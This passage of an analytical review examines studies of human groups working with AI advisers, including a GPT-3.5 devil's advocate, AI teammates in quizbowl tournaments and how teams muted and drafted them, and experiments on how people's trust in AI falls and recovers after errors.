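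Only the interactive advocate that opposed the AI system significantly raised accuracy compared with having no advocate (*p* = 0.047). The increase was 0.135 standard deviations, or at most about 7 percentage points, since the standard deviation for a right-or-wrong answer is at most about 0.5. The researchers compared four kinds of advocate with the control group on three outcomes, so one result this close to the significance threshold could easily arise by chance.

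None of the advocates significantly reduced how often groups accepted wrong predictions. Arguing against the majority had no significant effect on any of the three outcomes. Groups that saw only the opening criticisms of the AI seemed to follow its correct predictions more often, but this could be chance (*p* = 0.062).

A devil's advocate that opposes every prediction doesn't show which ones are wrong. It can help only by making people look at the case more carefully. GPT-3.5 sometimes did this, for example by reminding a group that a defendant was 21, not a juvenile. At other times it repeated itself or asked about facts that nobody had, and members ignored it or made fun of it.

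Groups most needed protection from bad advice on cases unlike those in the AI system's training data. Chiang and colleagues had deliberately left Black defendants with few earlier crimes out of that data. The system was right on 37.5% of these defendants and 62.5% of the others. The interactive advocate helped mainly with the other defendants. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 the system's predictions but did not tell it how they had trained the system, so it could not warn groups about this weakness.

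A stronger language model would argue better, but that could make things worse. An advocate that always opposes the AI system argues for the wrong answer whenever the system is right. That was about 56% of cases in this experiment, and it would be 80% with a system that was right 80% of the time. An advocate that spoke up only when it had evidence against a suggestion would avoid this problem.

Arguing also takes time. Groups with the interactive advocate that opposed the AI wrote about 200 more words than groups without one. Even if that is the total for all eight cases, it comes to 25 more words a case, which would take roughly ten seconds to say. That is twice as long as the 2026 quizbowl rules allow for discussion.

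Groups with an advocate had the highest accuracy of any condition, but their members rated their own performance lowest. They also rated their teammates' information as less useful, at 3.8 out of 5 compared with 4.4 in groups without an advocate. A team's impression of how well a discussion went may therefore be a poor guide to whether it helped.

### An AI with a vote

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Competent but Rigid*, made an AI system an equal member of a group. Ten pairs of English teachers each worked with the system to rank three student essays. All three members studied the essays separately, presented their rankings, discussed them for up to 15 minutes and voted. A neural network scored the essays for the system, and a hidden human operator followed set rules to decide when it would speak.

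Under these rules, when the two teachers preferred different essays, the system's vote decided the outcome if it matched one of theirs. The system could therefore break ties, a role that some of the groups judging defendants had given to COMPAS. Yet the teachers treated it as a secondary member. They thought it could make the decision more objective, but it could not take in their arguments or keep up with the discussion.

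The study was exploratory and did not test whether the system improved the rankings. The system is also out of date. Even GPT-3.5 could respond to what group members had just written, so people now have less reason to discount an AI member for failing to follow the conversation.

In early trials, participants said the system's blunt conclusions sounded like a "reference answer". Zheng and colleagues then made its wording more tentative when the neural network's confidence was low. A quiz team might be more willing to question a suggestion that sounds like one member's opinion.

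AI agents can also contribute facts without recommending an answer. In *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (2026), groups made forecasts in conversation, some with AI agents that offered evidence and reasoning. Groups with agents had a 25% lower average error on one of two types of question. The agents gave no opinions of their own, so groups could not end a disagreement by adopting one. But the human-only groups did not have the extra facts, so the improvement may have come from better information rather than better discussion.

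### When everyone hears the same suggestion

The calculation at the start of this section assumed that players notice mistakes independently. Such independence is less likely when an AI influences what the whole team talks about.

Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024), in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, gave teams of three or four people a 40-minute puzzle and a voice assistant, and varied how helpful the assistant was and how human it sounded. The assistant affected the words team members used with one another and what they paid attention to, whether or not it was helpful, and even when people said they had little trust in it.

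In a separate experiment, people answered customer complaints with the help of ChatGPT, which the researchers had set to be either empathetic or formal. The participants later used some of its language when they talked face to face with another person, with no AI present.

Riedl and colleagues studied language, attention and how teams understood their task, so these effects do not show that teams accepted wrong answers. But they point to one way a bad suggestion could make a team less likely to catch a mistake. If three players each have a 30% chance of noticing a mistake, the chance that at least one does is 66% when they think separately. If the suggestion leads all three to think the same way, so that they notice or miss the mistake together, the chance falls to 30%. This may have happened to the quizbowl teams that moved from Luxembourg towards Bonn and Brussels.

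Other experiments also found that groups can be misled. Zheng and colleagues cite an experiment by Foster and Coovert in which a simulated agent's recommendations significantly influenced groups of students, whether or not the recommendations were true. In *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025), 25 teams of three played a trivia game with a misleading AI. The teams gave its answers less weight as its mistakes mounted, but it still lowered their scores. Neither result shows whether people working alone would have done better.

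### What the quizbowl records leave out

The 2025 tournaments also can't show whether group discussion guards against bad advice, although their players were experienced and talked to one another directly. Gor and colleagues recorded only the answers that teams agreed on, so their records don't show when a player knew the answer but was overruled.

Suppose two players think the answer to the boron and fluorine question is carbon and the third thinks it is nitrogen. The team first answers carbon, then switches to nitrogen after seeing Magicarp's suggestion. The data would show that the AI corrected a wrong answer, but not that one player already had the right answer and the suggestion settled the disagreement in that player's favour.

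Cases where an AI backed an overruled teammate could make up a noticeable part of the gain from AI. If a player had already proposed the right answer in a tenth of the roughly 640 to 690 cases where the team was wrong and an AI was right, this happened about 64 to 69 times. Using an AI to break ties, which did little for the groups judging defendants, would have helped these teams because their AI systems were right more often.

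The records also don't show how teams went wrong. In the 11 cases where a team gave up a right answer, one player may have argued for keeping it, and better discussion might then have saved it. Alternatively, all the players may have changed their minds, leaving no one to defend it.

The tournament data also can't show how the same players would have used suggestions when answering alone, because players don't see suggestions before the tossups they answer individually. The 2024 quizbowl data from Gor and colleagues can't show the effect of discussion, because the members of its groups never conferred.

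To measure what discussion adds, the organisers could ask players to write down private answers before conferring and again after seeing the suggestions, before anyone speaks. They could then compare three results on each bonus part:

- the average accuracy of the players' second private answers
- the accuracy of a majority vote among those answers
- the accuracy of the team's final answer after discussion.

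The difference between the first two would show the benefit of having several players, and the difference between the last two would show the effect of talking. The experiment with COMPAS could not separate these effects because it compared groups only with individuals. Writing answers down might make players more reluctant to change them, so the organisers would also need to have teams go straight to discussion on some parts.

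## Silencing an AI teammate and learning which one to trust

Players can read a suggestion on a bonus and turn it down, but in the 2025 tournaments an AI teammate could answer a tossup without warning. Their only control on tossups was to mute it, either before the game or after any cycle, and it then stayed muted for the rest of the game.

One tossup began by describing "a large-headed man with a multi-colored top hat". A few words later, an AI system buzzed and answered Willy Wonka with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ. Gor and colleagues report that this led to an immediate request to mute the system.

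A muted AI teammate still gave suggestions on bonuses, often from a different model than the one that had buzzed. For example, one teammate used GPT-4.1 for tossups and GPT-4o for bonuses. A bad buzz was therefore weak evidence about the quality of that teammate's bonus suggestions.

### What a wrong buzz costs

A right answer earns 10 points and a wrong interruption loses 5, so a buzz breaks even at one-third accuracy if nothing else matters. But a team gets only one buzz per tossup and can earn the bonus only if it wins the tossup, according to QANTA's *Rules Overview* (2026), which covers the following year's competition. When an AI buzzes wrongly, its human teammates lose their chance to answer from a later, easier clue.

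Teams got 81.7% of bonus parts right, so a bonus was worth about 24.5 points on average and a won tossup about 34.5. Let *p* be the AI's chance of being right, and *t* the chance that a player would have won the tossup if the AI had stayed silent. Leaving aside penalties for the players' own mistakes, the AI's buzz breaks even when

34.5*p* − 5(1 − *p*) = 34.5*t*.

| Chance that a player would win the tossup later | Break-even accuracy, tossup points only | Break-even accuracy, including the bonus |
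|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33% | 13% |
| 20% | 47% | 30% |
| 40% | 60% | 48% |
| 60% | 73% | 65% |
| 80% | 87% | 83% |

The bonus alone makes guessing more attractive because it increases the reward without changing the penalty. But a wrong buzz also loses the players' chance at the tossup and its bonus, so the AI must be more accurate for buzzing to be worthwhile. Once that chance exceeds about 24%, the AI needs to be right more than a third of the time.

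A wrong buzz also lets the opponents hear the rest of the question and answer without risk. Counting their points against the team may change the break-even accuracy only slightly, because they could have won the tossup anyway. For example, suppose each side's players would win 40% of such tossups if the AI stayed silent, and the opponents would win 70% after a wrong buzz. The break-even accuracy is then 46%, close to the 48% in the table.

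In the tournaments, 20.0% of human buzzes were wrong, compared with 29.4% of AI buzzes. By the formula above, an AI that is right on 70.6% of its buzzes is worth keeping unless the players would win about two thirds of those tossups without it. A strong team could therefore do better by muting an AI that would help a weaker team.

Gor and colleagues take the two error rates as a sign that people were better calibrated. The rates also depend on how much each side knows and how long it waits, because waiting for easier clues reduces mistakes. Muted systems couldn't buzz, so the AI error rate probably leaves out some of the worst performers. Muting may also account for some of the 17.9% of tossups that a player answered before any AI had buzzed.

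### Whether muting helped

To find out whether muting paid off, Gor and colleagues estimated how many tossup points each team would have scored under other choices. One alternative was to leave the AI systems active all game. Another was the best possible muting, which they worked out with full knowledge of the questions and of how the systems would behave. Eight of the nine teams did better than they would have without muting, and these teams captured 79% of the possible gain:

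share of possible gain = (actual points − points without muting) / (best possible points − points without muting).

The estimate is most reliable for questions on which a team had muted a system, because the players' own result was recorded. It is less reliable where an active system buzzed early and was wrong, because nobody knows whether a player would have answered correctly. If Gor and colleagues counted only the 5 points that earlier muting would have saved, they underestimated the best possible score, and the 79% is too high. Suppose a team gained 79 points out of a possible 100 and lost the other 21 to wrong buzzes before it muted the system. If players would have answered half of those tossups correctly, each wrong buzz lost the team an average of 10 points instead of 5. The missed gain would then be 42 points, and the team's share of the possible gain would fall to 65%.

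The estimate also ignores bonuses, and including them can reverse the result for a single system. An AI that buzzes correctly once and wrongly three times loses 5 points on tossups, so muting it seems to help the team slightly. With an average bonus for the correct answer, the same AI earns the team 19.5 points. Muting it would then lose the team points, unless the players would have won at least one of those four tossups themselves.

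Gor and colleagues don't report what a team would have gained by muting both systems before every game. If one system would lower a team's score by 20 points and the other would raise it by 10, muting both gains the team 10 points, half of the 20 it would gain by muting only the harmful one. The team can do this without judging which system is better. Without that comparison, we can't judge from the 79% how well teams told good AI teammates from bad ones.

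Other evidence also suggests that teams were selective. They muted systems less when those systems had recently been accurate, and recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of muting. Muting rates ranged from 30% to 100% depending on the round's theme. Teams muted up to 30% more on themes that were hard for AI systems, such as music and spatial reasoning, and tended to leave the systems active on literature and military history. Players' expectations may partly explain these differences, because QANTA had told them some of the themes in advance and said that the questions were designed to stump computers.

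The number of mutings is uncertain. Gor and colleagues count about 150 muting decisions, but if muting lasts for the rest of a game, 24 games with two teams and two AI systems each allow only 96. The count may include decisions to leave a system active. In their discussion of limitations, they describe muting as an action required before each tossup. That would allow more than 96 decisions, but it conflicts with the rule they state elsewhere.

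### Too late or too early

Compared with the best possible policy, teams muted the AI at the right time in 9% of cases, late in 73% and early in 18%. When they muted early, they did so 9.8 questions too soon on average, which is almost half a game. Gor and colleagues report that, across all cases, teams muted an average of 3.4 questions early, and suggest that teams gave up on AI systems too soon after a few bad answers.

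These figures don't fit together. If the late mutings were late by an average of *d* questions, then

average delay = 0.73 × *d* − 0.18 × 9.8 = 0.73*d* − 1.8 questions.

Even if *d* were almost zero, teams would mute the AI only 1.8 questions early on average. A late muting must be at least one question late, which lowers the maximum average to about 1.0 questions early.

The most likely explanation is a reversed sign. If the average muting was 3.4 questions late, the late mutings missed the best moment by about seven questions. That agrees with the paper's finding that late mutings were more common than early ones but missed the best moment by fewer questions. In that case, teams usually erred by waiting too long.

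But calling some of these decisions "late" is harsh, because the best moment to mute a bad system is just before its first damaging mistake, and players learn about the mistake only afterwards. If the best policy was to mute the Willy Wonka system before that question, even the team that muted it straight away was late.

How many mistakes a team should tolerate depends on how good the players are. Suppose half of the AI systems are right on 80% of their buzzes and the other half on 40%, and a team can't tell which kind it has. Before the first buzz, the chance that the system will be right is 60%. After one wrong buzz, the chance that it is a poor system rises from 50% to 75%, and the chance that its next buzz will be right falls to 50%. After two wrong buzzes, the chance that the next will be right falls to 44%. Players who would win 40% of the tossups themselves need the system to be right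 on at least 48% of its buzzes, so they should mute it after the second mistake. Players who would win 60% need it to be right on at least 65%, so they should mute it from the start.

A mistake can also be more informative than this calculation allows. A system that answers "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence after one vague clue will probably keep buzzing too soon. But muting lasted for the rest of the game, so teams had reason to wait for more evidence.

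In 2026, QANTA began letting teams change a system's status at half-time, including unmuting it. Teams can also delegate one question at a time by choosing a mode in which the AI answers only when a player buzzes on its behalf, and players may see its confidence while the moderator reads. This mode might not have stopped the Willy Wonka buzz, though, because players who relied on the confidence score would have seen 90%.

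### Choosing teammates in the draft

Teams also showed which AI systems they trusted when they picked their teammates. At the in-person tournament, they drafted two systems before each round, picking in order from the lowest-scoring team to the highest and then in reverse. Online, the two opposing teams drafted before each game. At first, players did not know how good the systems were.

Gor and colleagues turned the picks into ratings and compared these with the systems' performance. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

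| How AI performance was measured | Online tournament | In-person tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of buzzes | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of first buzzes | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Points from tossups | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Points from bonuses | 0.43 | 0.74 |
| Points from both | 0.57 | 0.76 |

All ten correlations are positive, so teams drafted systems roughly in order of performance. But each correlation is based on only eight systems. The 95% confidence interval for the lowest runs from about −0.4 to 0.9, and for the highest from about 0.25 to 0.96, so the apparent difference between the two tournaments could be due to chance.

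If the difference is real, conversation between players may explain it. Gor and colleagues note that in-person players talked more among themselves about what the AI systems were like. A team could then have picked a good system because of what other players said, without learning anything from its own games. Distrust could also have lowered some of the scores, because a muted system can't earn tossup points. This effect can't be the whole explanation, since the correlations with buzz accuracy are about as high.

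### Learning to choose between suggestions

Gor and colleagues report that discernment, the rate at which teams picked the right suggestion when their AI systems disagreed, rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the rounds. They argue that the rise must reflect learning, because teams that deferred blindly would have stayed near 50%.

The starting figure of 27.1% is surprisingly low, since a team choosing at random between the two suggestions would be right 50% of the time. The measure may also count cases in which the team took neither suggestion. If so, a team that adopts a suggestion 54% of the time and chooses at random would get 27% of these questions right, and it would get 50% if it adopted a suggestion every time. Nearly half of the reported rise could then come from teams being more willing to use the AI, and only the rest would require better choices.

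The overall rate of discernment, 83.3%, is also higher than either figure. This could happen if the rate was even higher in the middle rounds, or if the 27.1% and 75.0% cover only some of the questions. Gor and colleagues say the improvement was greatest on the hardest questions, so the two figures may come from those. The final figure differs between the two versions of the paper, which is another sign that it is based on few decisions.

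Gor and colleagues report that errors fell from 28% to 18% over the bonus rounds, but the mix of teams changed along with their experience. Both tournaments began with a round robin, in which teams play one another in turn, and ended with single-elimination playoffs, in which losers drop out. Good teams therefore made a larger share of the decisions in later rounds. Suppose four teams get 36%, 32%, 24% and 20% of their final answers wrong, for an average of 28%. If only the best two reach the last round, the average falls to 22% without any team improving.

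The AI line-ups also changed. For the playoffs, the organisers let in-person teams draft AI systems before each game, as online teams already did, to give finalists a better chance of getting the systems they wanted. Better systems make fewer mistakes, and their good answers may also be easier to recognise. The opponent matters too. Only the team that wins a tossup sees suggestions on the bonus, so in a one-sided game the stronger team makes nearly all of the decisions.

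Each round also had its own theme, and a trend can depend heavily on the order of easy and hard cases. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* describes a pilot study in which participants, mostly nurses, rated AI recommendations on 21 invented medical cases. It reports that trust fell over one series of cases but stayed fairly stable over another. The theme order may have worked against the quizbowl teams. QANTA lists the third, fifth and seventh question sets as the hardest for computers, so if teams played the sets in numerical order, the last round was not easy.

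The released data would allow a fairer test. Researchers could follow only the teams that played in every round and compare their early and late choices between the same pairs of AI systems. They would also need to account for each question's difficulty.

### Strong teams and skilled use of AI

Gor and colleagues conclude that a team's skill at quizbowl did not predict its skill at using AI. But with nine teams, a correlation has to be at least 0.67 to reach the usual threshold for significance, so they could easily have missed a moderate relationship in either direction. They also write in an appendix that highly skilled players were better calibrated than less skilled ones, with a "gap" of 8% compared with 22%. They don't explain what the gap measures or how this result fits with their main conclusion.

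The draft makes it harder to compare teams' judgment, because the weakest teams chose their AI teammates first. A weak team with a good system can get a high final score by following it, while a strong team with a poor system has to work out when to ignore it. To compare their judgment, the organisers would need to give both teams the same suggestions on the same questions.

The one team that lost points by muting was also a strong one. Gor and colleagues say it muted too aggressively and missed correct AI buzzes. The team may have underestimated its AI teammates, or it may have correctly judged that its players would win most tossups anyway and then been unlucky.

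General experience with AI doesn't seem to make people much better at using it either. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) compared people who used AI more and less often on a question-answering task with an AI assistant. Over-reliance was between 26.9% and 29.9% in every group, and under-reliance was between 41.4% and 44.8%. Frequent users may learn little about when AI is wrong because they rarely find out whether its answers were correct.

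### Learning needs the right answers

Quizbowl players find out whether an answer was right, and experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) suggest that this matters a great deal. Students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with an assistant built on GPT-4.5. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. On the first four questions it was always right, right half the time or always wrong. On the fifth it always disagreed with the student, and the researchers recorded how often students gave in.

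| Fifth question | Assistant's earlier record | Gave in, told the right answer after each question | Gave in, not told |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the student was unsure of | Always right | 95% | 90% |
| One the student was unsure of | Half right | 80% | 88% |
| One the student was unsure of | Always wrong | 61% | 89% |
| One the student had confidently got right | Always right | 67% | 38% |
| One the student had confidently got right | Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

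Students who never learned the right answers gave in about as often to an assistant that had been wrong four times as to one that had been right four times. Those who did learn the answers adjusted within four questions, though 61% still gave in to the unreliable assistant when unsure.

Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in an assistant and lose it when the assistant makes mistakes, rather than gaining trust as it proves reliable. That fits the questions students were unsure of, where trust was already near its maximum, but it fits less well where students were confident. On those questions, 67% gave in to an assistant they knew had been right every time, compared with 38% who had the same assistant but never learned its record. The first group seems to have gained trust, which hurt them because the assistant was arguing for the wrong answer on these questions.

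A quiz team faces the same danger when the theme changes. A team that has learned to trust an AI on military history may then drop a right answer about music because the AI suggests a wrong one.

People can also learn to correct for an AI's misleading confidence scores. *Learning to Trust* (2026) explains this with a model in which, after each answer, people adjust both how much they trust the AI overall and how much weight they give its confidence scores. They learn most from the most informative errors. In quizbowl, a team might keep using RodeRunner's suggestions but stop being swayed when it reports 93% confidence.

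### How trust falls and recovers

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, measured trust through bets. Participants saw 60 questions about invented facts, so nobody could know the answers. Each question came with an AI's answer and confidence. Participants judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment and then learned the result.

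For one group, the AI's confidence was a good guide throughout. Another group had ten ordinary questions, then five on which the AI was highly confident but wrong, then 45 more ordinary ones. The second group bet about 5 cents on average and judged 78% of answers correctly, compared with 7 cents and 89% in the first group. Five correct answers given with low confidence did less harm than five confident errors.

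The researchers also varied the number of confident errors.

| Confident errors | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgments up to question 40 | Correct judgments after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% |
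| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

After five or more errors, people's judgments improved again on later questions, but their bets hardly did. They seem to have relearned how to read the confidence scores while remaining wary of the AI. On the ordinary questions, someone who accepted every answer with at least 45% confidence would have been right 91% of the time, both before and after the errors. The lasting caution therefore cost people money, although they could not have known that the confident errors were over.

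A single confident error did not significantly reduce bets (*p* = 0.24), whereas the Willy Wonka answer was enough to get a system muted. Muting is all or nothing, unlike a bet, which can shrink by a cent. The wrong buzz also lost the whole team its chance at a tossup, and the answer was absurd. This was only one case, though, and most teams were apparently slower to act, since 73% of mutings came late.

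An AI's mistake may reduce trust more when it contradicts a correct answer someone has already given. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust* tested an AI that checks whether a pharmacist has filled a prescription with the right pills. Its false alarms reduced trust more when they came after pharmacists had correctly approved the pills than when its verdict was visible from the start. In quizbowl bonuses, players also answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, so a wrong suggestion may reduce their trust more than it would if they saw it along with the question.

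Whether people recover from an AI's errors depends on what researchers measure. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, people's performance with an AI and their self-reported reliance on it returned to earlier levels after a run of errors ended, but their stated trust did not. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) tracked people's trust in a robot that delivered materials. Average trust was 76.5 after a success, 57.0 after a failure and 65.6 after the robot apologised with a sad face, a recovery of 44% of the loss. A review, *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, found few studies on whether the timing of errors matters, and their results conflict.

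Distrust caused by an AI's errors on one task can also spread to others. When Dhuliawala and colleagues mixed trivia with mathematics and put the confident errors in only one of the two, bets fell by about 0.9 cents on the affected subject and 0.5 cents on the other. Quizbowl teams may likewise have distrusted bonus suggestions from systems they had muted, though these often came from a different model than the systems' buzzes. The tournament records include each system's mute status and suggestions, so researchers could check whether teams rejected more right answers from muted systems than from equally accurate unmuted ones.
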